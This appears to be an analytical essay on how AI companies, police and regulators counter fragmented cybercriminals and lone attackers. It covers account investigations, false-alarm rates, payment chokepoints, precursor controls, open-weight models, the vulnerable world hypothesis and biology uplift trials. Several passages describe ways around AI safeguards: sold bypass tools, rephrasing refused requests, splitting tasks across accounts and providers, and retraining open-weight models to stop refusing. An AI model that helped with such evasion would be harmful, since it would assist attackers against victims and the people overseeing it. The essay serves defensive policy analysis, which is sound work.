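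Tracking known attackers makes sense if a few people commit a large share of offences. The College of Policing (2021), the professional body for police in England and Wales, says there is very strong evidence that crime is highly concentrated, and notes that some offenders commit far more crimes than others. When Ratcliffe wrote, few people had evaluated intelligence-led policing as a whole, but studies had found that seeking out and arresting serious repeat offenders could prevent crime.

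Police can also rank offenders by the harm they do. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi, in *Harm-focused offender triage and prioritization*, tested a system in Philadelphia that scores people by the harm of their crimes and lowers the score if they stop offending. But someone with no known crimes has no score, even if they are planning something dangerous.

### From a lead to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators get leads from detection software, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They study a user's activity, try to identify the user, and ban the accounts involved. They use their findings to improve the company's safeguards, and share some of those findings with governments, other companies and the public.

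An investigation can start from a small lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake Israeli think tank with copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. In another case, scammers using ChatGPT to write text messages happened to send one to an OpenAI investigator.

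Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that matched a known Chinese-language phishing operation. One account was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. They used different tools, but Anthropic connected them through similar methods and aims.

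Linking accounts helps most against groups. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance of noticing any one account, and that finding one leads them to the rest. A group with 20 accounts has an 88% chance of losing them all, compared with 10% for a person with a single account.

Tracking a persistent group can also help its victims. By following one Russian espionage group, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack, including government ministries, embassies and drone companies.

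Companies can fill gaps in each other's records. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI recognised it as the work of an actor it had banned the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes banning accounts that helped run a romance scam and passing the findings to others in the industry, including Meta, which investigated further.

Shared warnings are less useful when attackers don't repeat themselves. If a gang uses the same web address for 20 attacks, a warning after the first could help block the other 19. The warning wouldn't help block the later attacks if 20 people each attacked once from their own address. Platforms have a similar problem with terrorist material. Kelley and colleagues describe a shared database of over 2.3 million digital fingerprints for recognising known images, videos and texts, but newly made material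 may match none of them.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 was a network that sold illicit access to AI services, including Microsoft's. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides the network's members into three groups. Creators wrote tools to bypass the services' safeguards, providers adapted and sold the tools, and users made forbidden content, often sexual images of celebrities. The network accessed the services with customers' login details, which it had found in public sources.

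In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website the network relied on. When the court unsealed the case in January, its members speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

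One of the emails claimed that a single proxy, which passed customers' requests to the stolen accounts, had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft could not realistically have sued them all, but it could pursue the few sellers they depended on.

The quarrels suggest that the members knew enough about each other to be useful informants. They are weaker evidence for Microsoft's claim that the lawsuit had a powerful deterrent effect. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its past operations, mentions no arrests or convictions in this case, though it does mention arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt over two phishing services.

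### What twenty investigations can cover

Suppose a company has enough staff to investigate and stop 20 actors. How much harm this prevents depends on how many actors there are and how unequal they are. One possibility is that harm falls in proportion to rank, so the second-worst actor does half as much harm as the worst, the third does a third as much, and so on. With n actors, the top 20 then account for

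(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

of the total. The top line comes to about 3.6. The bottom line is about 5.2 for 100 actors and 9.8 for 10,000.

| | Top 20 of 100 actors | Top 20 of 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls in proportion to rank | 69% | 37% |
| All actors do equal harm | 20% | 0.2% |

If some actors do far more harm than others, the same 20 investigations still cover more than a third of the harm after the number of actors grows a hundredfold. To cover 69% again, the company would need about 500 investigations, 25 times as many. If all actors do equal harm, it would need 6,900.

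The better results also depend on knowing who the worst actors are. If the company picked 20 of the 10,000 at random, it would cover 0.2% of the harm on average, even if the harm were spread very unevenly among them. Identifying the worst actors may be getting harder. Anthropic warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, and Guru and colleagues found that the riskiest users are not always the most active.

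We don't know which row of the table is closer to reality on AI platforms. The risk scores that Guru and colleagues gave banned accounts don't settle this, because they don't measure actual damage. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, and warns that they aren't typical.

OpenAI's total is just as hard to interpret. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in about 20 months. Forty networks would account for 44% of all harm if they were the most harmful of 10,000 actors and harm were inversely proportional to rank, but 0.4% if all 10,000 were equally harmful.

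There is some reason to expect harm to be unequal across attackers, since scam centres with many staff use the same chatbots as people working alone. Companies could learn more by investigating a random sample of the accounts their software flags, as well as the accounts other leads point to. They could then publish how much of the harm came from the worst few. But the harm would be hard to measure because most of it happens off the platform. OpenAI often had only the scammers' own messages as evidence of how much they had stolen.

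### Newcomers and returning users

New attackers may finish before investigators can stop them. Black Kite found that the median lifespan of new ransomware groups fell from 12.8 months to 4.9 in a year. If groups do harm at a steady rate and investigators take three months to stop each one, they would prevent 77% of the harm from a group that would otherwise have lasted 12.8 months, but only 39% from one that would have lasted 4.9. They would prevent none of the harm from someone who attacks once in the first week.

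AI companies do have one advantage over police, because they can start a record on a newcomer at the first request, possibly long before there is a victim. For example, OpenAI saw a Russian-speaking user repeatedly return to the same malicious code across conversations, which suggested a continuing project.

Banned users can also come back. OpenAI exposed Stop News, a covert Russian influence operation, in 2024 and banned more of its accounts in 2025. By then the operators made far fewer images, but they still wrote for websites posing as the same news outlets as before. An attacker with no brand or audience to preserve could change all its habits and be much harder to recognise.

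Replacement accounts can be easy to get. A Vietnamese group called Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale, according to Microsoft. Seizing the group's infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by roughly 60%, but many continued. The accounts weren't necessarily for AI services, but similar sellers could supply those too.

A ban achieves little if the company is slow to spot the user's next account. If the company takes 20 days to spot each account and the user takes one day to replace it, the user has access 95% of the time. If the company takes only one day, the user has access 50% of the time.

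Attackers are even harder to track when they use stolen accounts, because the accounts belong to legitimate customers. Anthropic found that one attacker had stolen a victim's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model at the owner's expense. The attacker used the key against other organisations for about three weeks, and broke into a French retail chain.

Companies can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese models that the operation ran locally.

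OpenAI found out about the campaign because the user came back. If a ban drives someone to a private model for good, the company can no longer see what they do. It may learn more by watching an account for a while before closing it, as Dutch police did when they secretly ran the Hansa drug market. But that means letting a suspected criminal keep using the product, which is hard to justify if people are losing money.

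### When most alarms are false

Before investigators can track an attacker, they have to find one among many ordinary users. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10 million users are malicious, and its software flags 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The software would produce 990 correct alarms and 99,990 false ones, so only about 1% of the flagged users would be malicious. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would need nearly 17,000 hours to check them all.

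A second check can help a lot. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 980 malicious users and 1,000 innocent ones remain flagged, so roughly half of the alarms are correct. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. A professional who tests companies' security with their permission might set off both, because the work looks like an attack.

OpenAI says a meaningful share of malicious activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could easily be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website, so its investigators look for patterns in what a user does over time. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to carry them out. A filter that flagged every conversation containing a scam message could therefore flag up to three potential victims for every scammer.

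Fragmentation adds little work to this first stage, because the amount of screening depends mostly on the number of innocent users. With 10,000 malicious users instead of 1,000, the software would raise about 110,000 alarms instead of 101,000, and 9% of them would be correct instead of 1%. Investigating the malicious users it finds would take much more work, since there would be ten times as many, and each may be doing less harm.

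### What lone terrorists give away

Counterterrorism agencies have a similar problem with people who plan attacks alone. A cell of five has ten pairs of people who might call or message each other, and any of the five could turn informer. A lone attacker has no accomplices, so there are fewer communications to intercept. Yet *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman et al., 2018) found that many lone attackers reveal their plans before they act.

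Such warnings look clearer in hindsight because researchers can start with a known attacker and search for what he said beforehand, whereas police have to start with everyone who says something alarming. If 60 future attackers revealed their plans and 60,000 other people made similar threats but never acted on them, only about one threat in 1,000 would come from a future attacker.

Cybercriminals may also reveal less than terrorists, who usually want people to know why they attacked. Someone who is stealing money has every reason to keep quiet. Young hackers who want attention are more like terrorists in this respect, such as the Osaka student who announced his attack in advance.

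### When one company sees the whole job

AI that lets attackers work without accomplices could make them easier to watch, because even a secretive attacker has to tell the model what to do. Investigators may need messages from a gang's coder, translator and negotiator to understand an attack the three carried out together. If one person uses a single hosted model (one that runs on the AI company's servers) for all three jobs, the company has the whole plan in its records.

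Some users openly reveal what they are doing. One of the scam workers in Cambodia whom OpenAI banned listed "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. The same network had ChatGPT write reports listing each victim and how much the scammers hoped to take. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote status reports describing an operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of accounts that asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that revealed the operators' security concerns.

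The company can even know more about an operation than some of the people involved. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre that Russian operatives secretly ran in Latin America. OpenAI believes the local researchers did not know who they were working for.

These examples come from organisations, though, and much of the revealing material was paperwork for managers. Someone who works alone has no manager to report to, so they would mostly reveal technical work, such as code that won't run or a server they can't get into. This work could identify the target before the attack succeeds, but it also looks more like ordinary programming or security testing.

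Attackers can also divide their work so that no single account shows all of it. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to have one narrow job, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a private network. The person who breached nine Mexican government agencies used both Claude and ChatGPT, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had the full record.

The argument is therefore strongest for beginners, who need the most help and are least able to run their own model or split the work into parts that look harmless. Someone with moderate skill could use a hosted model for those parts and do the rest privately. If such people gain the most from AI, as CrowdStrike believes, companies will see less of the attackers who matter most.

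Watching many small offenders also intrudes on more people. Ratcliffe warned that intelligence-led policing could extend invasive tactics, once reserved for serious criminals, to people who commit minor crimes. Investigators at AI companies would also have to examine the conversations of many innocent users, about 100 for every attacker they found if they used only the first check in the screening example.

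## Which controls work without knowing who the attacker is?

People who make methamphetamine at home need a chemical found in cold medicine. A pharmacy can limit how much of this medicine it sells to each customer without knowing which customers are making drugs. Controls like this act on a chokepoint, which is a supplier or service that many actors depend on and that companies or governments can control.

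Chokepoints are attractive in a fragmented market because the defender's work depends on the number of suppliers rather than the number of attackers. Suppose 1,000 equally active attackers rent their tools from a few suppliers, and the largest supplier serves 60% of them. Stopping one attacker prevents at most 0.1% of attacks. Closing the largest supplier prevents 30% of attacks if half of its customers' attacks resume with tools from elsewhere, and 6% if nine tenths resume.

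A chokepoint therefore needs few suppliers and poor substitutes. Somebody also has to be able to make the suppliers cooperate, which is difficult if they are criminals or work in a country that protects them.

### Three banks behind most spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) identified the best-known chokepoint in cybercrime by studying junk email. For *Click Trajectories*, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed orders to find out who handled the money.

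One email advertising Viagra came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and linked to a web address registered nine days earlier. A machine in China directed visitors to a shop hosted in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days after the order.

Much of the spammers' infrastructure was concentrated in a few places. One company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, and more than 80% of the spam led to sites on just 100 internet addresses. But spammers could easily replace both kinds of address. New web addresses cost under a dollar each in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10.

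Banks were much harder to replace. Three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, measured by spam volume. Thousands of banks existed, but few would knowingly accept such risky customers, and the researchers found no provider that would open an account in less than five days. They kept ordering for another four months and came across only one new bank.

### Cutting off the payments

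Card networks and the owners of copied brands soon began to act on this weakness, without needing to know who had sent the spam. A brand owner would buy a fake product, and the card network would use the payment to identify the seller's bank. The bank then had to deal with the account or risk a fine.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results by attempting 676 purchases from 40 sales operations over two years. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint, so they checked what happened on their next attempted purchase from the same operation. For comparison, they did the same for accounts that disappeared without a known complaint.

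| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints led both kinds of seller to change banks, but only the software sellers became more likely to stop taking payments. The software figures come from only 16 accounts, though messages from the sellers support them. In November 2011, one operation told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon reported that all the counterfeit software operations had closed.

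McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one large manufacturer targeted every seller and then each new account they opened. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and the medicine market was larger and more profitable. A Latvian bank that served software sellers also collapsed at about the same time, so the manufacturer's complaints may not fully explain the campaign's success.

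Even a seller who found a new bank could lose a lot of money. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky customer's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. If a seller took in $50,000 a day, the bank would hold up to $900,000, and the seller might never get it back.

Medicine sellers adapted in ways that also lost them customers. Some tried to weed out undercover buyers by phoning customers or asking for photo ID. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through, and another wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Other sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of medicine payments with a false description rose from about 10% at the start of the study to nearly 70% in its last two months.

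Some software sellers tried PayPal and bitcoin, apparently without success. Their customers could shop elsewhere if paying was too much trouble. Ransomware victims can't, so extortionists can demand cryptocurrency and avoid the card networks. Booters are more like spammers than extortionists because they need willing customers. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off booters' payments can limit what they do and make accepting money riskier.

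### Cold medicine and home laboratories

Methamphetamine is a harder test because its makers included thousands of people with small home laboratories. Most recipes require ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which only large industrial plants can make, so these chemicals seem to be an ideal chokepoint.

American governments have repeatedly regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used to make methamphetamine, since 1988. The first law covered bulk powder but not tablets or other processed forms. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets, and a 1996 law restricted larger sales of other products containing these chemicals but exempted blister packs. Each time, methamphetamine makers switched to whatever was still unregulated, and many ended up buying ordinary cold medicine.

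The most dramatic disruption came in mid-1995, when the federal government cut off much of the supply of methamphetamine ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within eighteen.

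Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain the two chemicals. Pharmacies had to limit purchases and keep the medicines out of customers' reach. Most states also required identification, and many required a log of buyers. Police were already discovering fewer laboratories, so comparing the counts before and after the laws would have overstated the laws' effect. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used differences in when states acted to separate that effect from the national trend.

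They estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. The true fall may be slightly larger, because the logs helped some police forces find laboratories they would otherwise have missed. But the researchers found no increase in price, no fall in purity, no change in drug arrests and no drop in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients.

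The likely explanation is that drug users switched to imports. According to US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimates, smaller domestic laboratories supplied about 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Cutting their output by a quarter would remove only about 9% of the total supply, and imports from Mexico were rising at the time. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found a similar pattern for a stricter law that made the medicines prescription-only. Such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but the researchers saw no effect on prices.

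Over the longer term, home production almost disappeared. The DEA recorded almost 24,000 laboratories, dumpsites and equipment finds in 2004 and 890 in 2019, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico’s domestic market*. The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2023 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking* separately reports that regional task forces seized 5,000 laboratories in 2012 and 34 in 2023.

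The drug itself remained plentiful. The price of a pure gram fell 17.6% between 2013 and 2017, according to the DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment*, and samples tested in 2023 were 94.9% pure on average. Mexican groups are now the main suppliers. When Mexico began tightening its own rules in 2007, these groups switched to ingredients that were easier to get, and home producers in the United States could not match their prices or purity.

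Controls on ingredients may therefore have helped to concentrate the market. The same may have happened in the Czech Republic, where small laboratories also dominated. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes how organised crime and foreigners became more involved after the country introduced controls, while arrests and poisonings did not appear to improve.

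Worldwide figures show a similar pattern. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the United Nations drugs agency (UNODC), reports that methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024 while the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94%. It attributes this partly to larger-scale production and moves to countries with weaker controls. Some countries also stopped counting storage and packaging sites as laboratories, so the real fall is smaller.

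The American laws did have benefits. Home laboratories can catch fire and leave toxic waste, so closing them helps the neighbours even if nobody uses less of the drug. But the laws also inconvenienced people who wanted the medicine for a cold. If showing identification adds a minute to each of 10 million purchases, customers lose nearly 170,000 hours. That loss is the same whether the customers include 100 drug makers or 10,000, so a broad control becomes more worthwhile as the number of offenders grows, provided that it still stops them.

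### Suppliers that cybercriminals share

One phishing kit seller can serve hundreds of attackers, so shutting down a seller could disrupt many of them at once. But kits are only software, and a customer who loses one can rent or copy another. In September 2025 Microsoft used a court order to seize 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, a service that rented out kits for imitating Microsoft's login pages. The number of websites seized is weak evidence of how many attacks stopped.

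Some hosting companies knowingly serve criminals and ignore complaints. The US Treasury sanctioned one of them, the Russian company Aeza, in July 2025. In November it also sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain that it said Aeza was using as a front to move its infrastructure. Sanctions can stop lawful companies from dealing with a host, but Aeza could operate under a new name within months, and the Treasury then had to sanction that company too.

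Cryptocurrency exchanges are closer to the banks in the spam study, because criminals need somewhere that can turn large sums into ordinary money. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized the websites of Garantex, a Russian exchange that had handled at least $96 billion since 2019. Tether, the company behind a widely used digital currency, froze some of the exchange's funds. In August the US Treasury sanctioned Grinex, which it said Garantex's employees had created as a replacement.

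The campaign against spam had an advantage over all these actions. Visa could fine a bank in Azerbaijan because the bank wanted to keep dealing with Visa. A criminal exchange in Russia may have little to lose by ignoring American officials, but the lawful exchanges it trades with have more to lose. Pressuring those lawful exchanges may work better than closing one criminal supplier after another.

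Governments can also restrict who may pay a ransom. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Such a ban works without identifying any attacker because it lowers what all attackers expect to earn.

A ban on ransom payments might have to be very effective to deter attackers. With 23% of victims paying and a median payment of $400,000, an attack brings in roughly $92,000 on average. If only 5% paid, it would still bring in about $20,000, while access to a company's network costs a few hundred dollars. Attacks have other costs, but many would probably remain profitable. A partial ban could also push attackers towards victims who are still allowed to pay. A hospital that can't restore its records would lose the option of paying as a last resort, or might pay in secret.

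### AI companies as a chokepoint

If newcomers depend on AI, the companies that provide it could become a chokepoint too. Refusals and automatic blocks apply to every user from the first request, whereas an investigation takes time and usually follows suspicious activity. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited requests in real time, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk.

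Many requests are harder to classify. A professional security tester and an attacker may both ask how to move between machines inside a company's network. Anthropic sends riskier requests of this kind through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who do defensive work keep using the models for it. Anthropic has to recognise some of the people who are not attackers, but it still doesn't need to know who the attackers are.

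Blocking requests can give much more or less protection than the block rate suggests, depending on how many times an attacker can retry. Suppose an attack needs help with ten steps, and the safeguards block half of the requests for each one. An attacker who gets one try at each step has about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten answers. If the attacker can rephrase and try each request five times, the chance rises to about 73%, assuming that each try is independent. A company can prevent many of these retries by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests, as long as the attacker can't easily get another account.

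Evidence from criminals is fairly encouraging. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI companies' restrictions are having a real effect in preventing new harms from growing. But refusals did not stop the person who breached nine Mexican government agencies. Restrictions probably hinder beginners more than skilled attackers.

The counterfeit software campaign suggests that all the leading companies would need similar rules. If only one blocked a request, an attacker could take it to a competitor, just as the medicine sellers moved to other banks. The rules also have to work in coding tools, since 80% of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code.

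These controls block some lawful users' requests and reduce their privacy. Someone employed by a security company can probably prove where they work easily, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no comparable proof, even though their work could protect thousands of people. Attackers would also have reason to steal verified accounts. If 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers want the same help, a check that turns away 5% of the defenders and 95% of the attackers would block 500 defenders to stop 95 attackers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the attackers could do and whether they could get help elsewhere.

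### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative source. Once someone has downloaded the files, the developer can't block a request, suspend an account or ask for identification. People can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests.

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model might still be good at hacking, though, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving. Removing those skills too would make the model worse for lawful customers.

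Someone with enough skill and computing power could also train the model further on the missing material, then share the retrained model with people who have neither.

Open-weight models could weaken the AI chokepoint as imports weakened controls on cold medicine. If American companies block the use of their models for cyberattacks but a foreign model works almost as well, attackers will switch. Restrictions on the best hosted models may still delay attackers' access to new abilities until open-weight models catch up, and defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses.

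The largest open-weight models also need more computing power than most people have at home, which is why many users rent it. The companies that rent it out could block some misuse, but there are many of them, and an attacker could switch to another almost as easily as spammers moved their websites.

### Defending the victims

Potential victims can also protect themselves without knowing who might attack them. The Gentlemen, for example, got most of their stock of hacked firewalls through a single flaw. Installing the update that fixes such a flaw keeps out everyone who relies on the flaw, whether one gang or a thousand beginners. But the update has to be installed before attackers get in, because it doesn't remove those already inside.

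Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into a company, independently of the others. With 10 attackers, the chance that at least one gets in is about 10%. With 100 attackers, it is 63%. If better security cuts each attacker's chance to 0.1%, the company is back to about 10% even with 100 attackers. So to keep the risk steady, defences need to improve about as fast as the number of attackers grows, but nobody has to identify the attackers.

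AI may make it harder to patch in time by helping attackers find and use flaws sooner. If attackers start using a flaw five days after it becomes public and a company takes 30 days to install the update, the company is exposed for 25 days. If attackers need only one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, but it falls to nine if the company also cuts its own time to ten days. The company can therefore gain more from installing updates faster than it loses from faster attackers.

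Backups limit the damage when an attacker gets in. They become more important if fragmentation brings in careless attackers such as Obscura and BlackCard, since paying a ransom won't recover files that the attackers have destroyed. But backups only help if the intruder can't reach them, and they don't stop anyone from publishing stolen data.

Better security at one company may just send attackers to another. If RUSI is right that the supply of poorly protected victims is effectively unlimited, total attacks will hardly fall until a large share of organisations improve their security. Backups do more to help other organisations, because every victim who can recover without paying makes extortion less profitable for all attackers.

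These controls burden the people they protect. A factory may have to stop production to install an update, and the update may break a working machine. A small business may have nobody who knows how to install updates or make backups, so the software it buys would have to do both by default.

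## Does fragmentation matter more when one attack could kill many people?

A company with good backups can survive a ransomware attack, so blocking most attackers is useful even if a few get through. If any one attacker could kill thousands of people, for example with a biological weapon, blocking most of them would not be enough.

Suppose that N people each try to carry out such an attack, and that each has a chance p of succeeding, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

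1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 1% with 100 people and 63% with 10,000. Stopping 90% of the 10,000 would be an excellent result against ransomware, but it would still leave an almost 10% chance of an attack that could kill many people.

When each attacker's chance of success is small, the chance that at least one succeeds depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. Splitting up an existing group can therefore reduce the risk. If 100 people working together have a 10% chance of success, and each working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance, breaking up the group cuts the risk from 10% to about 1%. The danger comes from people who could not have attempted an attack before.

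The increase from 1% to 63% also depends on the assumptions that newcomers are as capable as the original 100 and that their attempts are unrelated. The table shows the results without those assumptions.

| Who tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 people with a 1 in 10,000 chance each | 1% |
| 10,000 people with the same chance each | 63% |
| The original 100, plus 9,900 newcomers with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each | 2% |
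| 10,000 people who all follow the same doubtful plan | 10% |
| The original 100, after AI makes each five times as likely to succeed | 5% |

In the shared plan example, the plan has a 90% chance of being unworkable for everyone and a 10% chance of giving each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Each person's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000, but usually they all fail, and if the plan does work, about ten of them succeed. People who take advice from the same AI model might share its mistakes in this way.

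### The vulnerable world hypothesis

N includes only people who would try an attack, and most people who could kill thousands don't want to. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that this may not protect us if destruction becomes easy enough.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Of the millions of people able to build one, some would use it out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". If a million people had the means and one in 100,000 had the will, there would be ten attackers. The chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 0.1% if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and 65% if each had a one in ten chance.

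Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. States currently can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together.

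A weapon can create this danger even if it takes some effort to make. Bostrom considers one that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if each team could produce one small nuclear bomb. But he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if each team could produce a disease capable of killing billions, because a single team would be enough to cause the collapse.

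Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's most general remedy is constant surveillance of everyone, which a government could also use for repression, and repression might radicalise more people.

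Another objection is that similar warnings have been wrong before. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these forecasts after roughly 25 years, when the predicted catastrophe had still not happened. But the chance of going 25 years without one would be 60% if the annual chance of an attack were 2%, and only 7% if it were 10%. The record is therefore better evidence against an annual chance of 10% than against one of 2%. It also predates AI that could give expert advice.

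### What held Aum Shinrikyo back

Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. Much of what is known about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study based on interviews and letters with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the study in its early stages, draws lessons from it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in 1990 and 1993 but apparently harmed nobody with them, though it did kill people with chemical weapons.

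So money and organisation were not enough. Bleek emphasises that the programme's head lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Richard Danzig, who led the study, called this a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Bleek thinks several other problems would probably have stopped the cult even if it had solved its most immediate one. But he blames its bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might get further.

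Aum's size also gave the police several chances to stop it. In 1990, they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't revive them until 1992. Neighbours later complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Someone working alone would give police fewer such chances, but would also lack Aum's money, buildings and helpers.

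### Can AI replace laboratory experience?

An AI model might have helped Aum's scientists find what they were doing wrong. Researchers study this sort of help with harmless stand-in tasks, partly because testing it on real weapons could break the law or international treaties. The largest public trial in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

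Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

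So few people finished that the AI users' true success rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. The AI users did tend to get further before failing. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values again included no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

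AI made much more difference to novices working on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

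The gap between the two studies may partly reflect bad AI advice rather than a lack of practical skill, which seemed to be the main barrier for Aum. For one task in the laboratory trial, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the trial's chat records and notebooks and found that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination that could work, often because the AI had given bad advice. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

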